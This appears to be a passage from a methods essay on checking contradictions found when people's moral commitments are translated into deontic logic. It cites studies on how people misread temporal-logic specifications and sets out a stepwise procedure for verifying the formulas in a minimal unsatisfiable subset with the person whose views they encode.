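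Evidence about other logics suggests that showing people the formulas is not enough. *STL* (2023) tested whether people, some with no training in formal methods, could use specifications in temporal logic, which describes how a system behaves over time, to judge the system's behaviour. The paper concludes that such specifications are not inherently understandable and that experts overestimate how understandable they are. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a multi-year study of misconceptions about temporal logic, warns that a tool will apply a misunderstood formula without any safeguard. Deontic formulas may be easier or harder to read, and nobody seems to have tested people on formulas of their own moral views. Until someone does, it is safer to ask people to judge cases like Leila's than to approve p → O(k).

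### In what order to check a flagged conflict

When the solver reports a contradiction, a careful system would start with the members of one MUS, such as {C1, C3, F1}. All three are necessary for this conflict, so a single mistranslation among them may be enough to explain it, and three sentences are few enough to check thoroughly. The cheapest checks should come first:

1. Put each formula into English with a template and compare it with the person's own words in both directions, looking especially for lost conditions. Compare the dictionary entries too. If Ana only said, "I'll try to come", the atom p is already wrong.
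2. Have more than one model translate the three sentences again, separately and without knowing the verdict, but with the same dictionary. Use the solver to find cases on which the translations differ.
3. Turn those cases into questions about other people, and ask them before revealing the conflict. Also ask about the consequence that produces the contradiction, even if all the translations agree, because they may share a mistake.
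4. Correct any formula that the answers show to be wrong, and rerun the solver on the whole set. The correction may remove this conflict, leave it in place or expose another.
5. If the conflict remains, show the person the exact rules in English and ask them to confirm each one. Then explain the contradiction.

If the person can't answer a question in step 3, the system should keep both readings and report which of them leads to a conflict. It can then move on to the next MUS. In Ana's case under KD, the next MUS is the conflict between her two duties, and only C2, F2, F3 and the principles about obligation that connect them still need checking.
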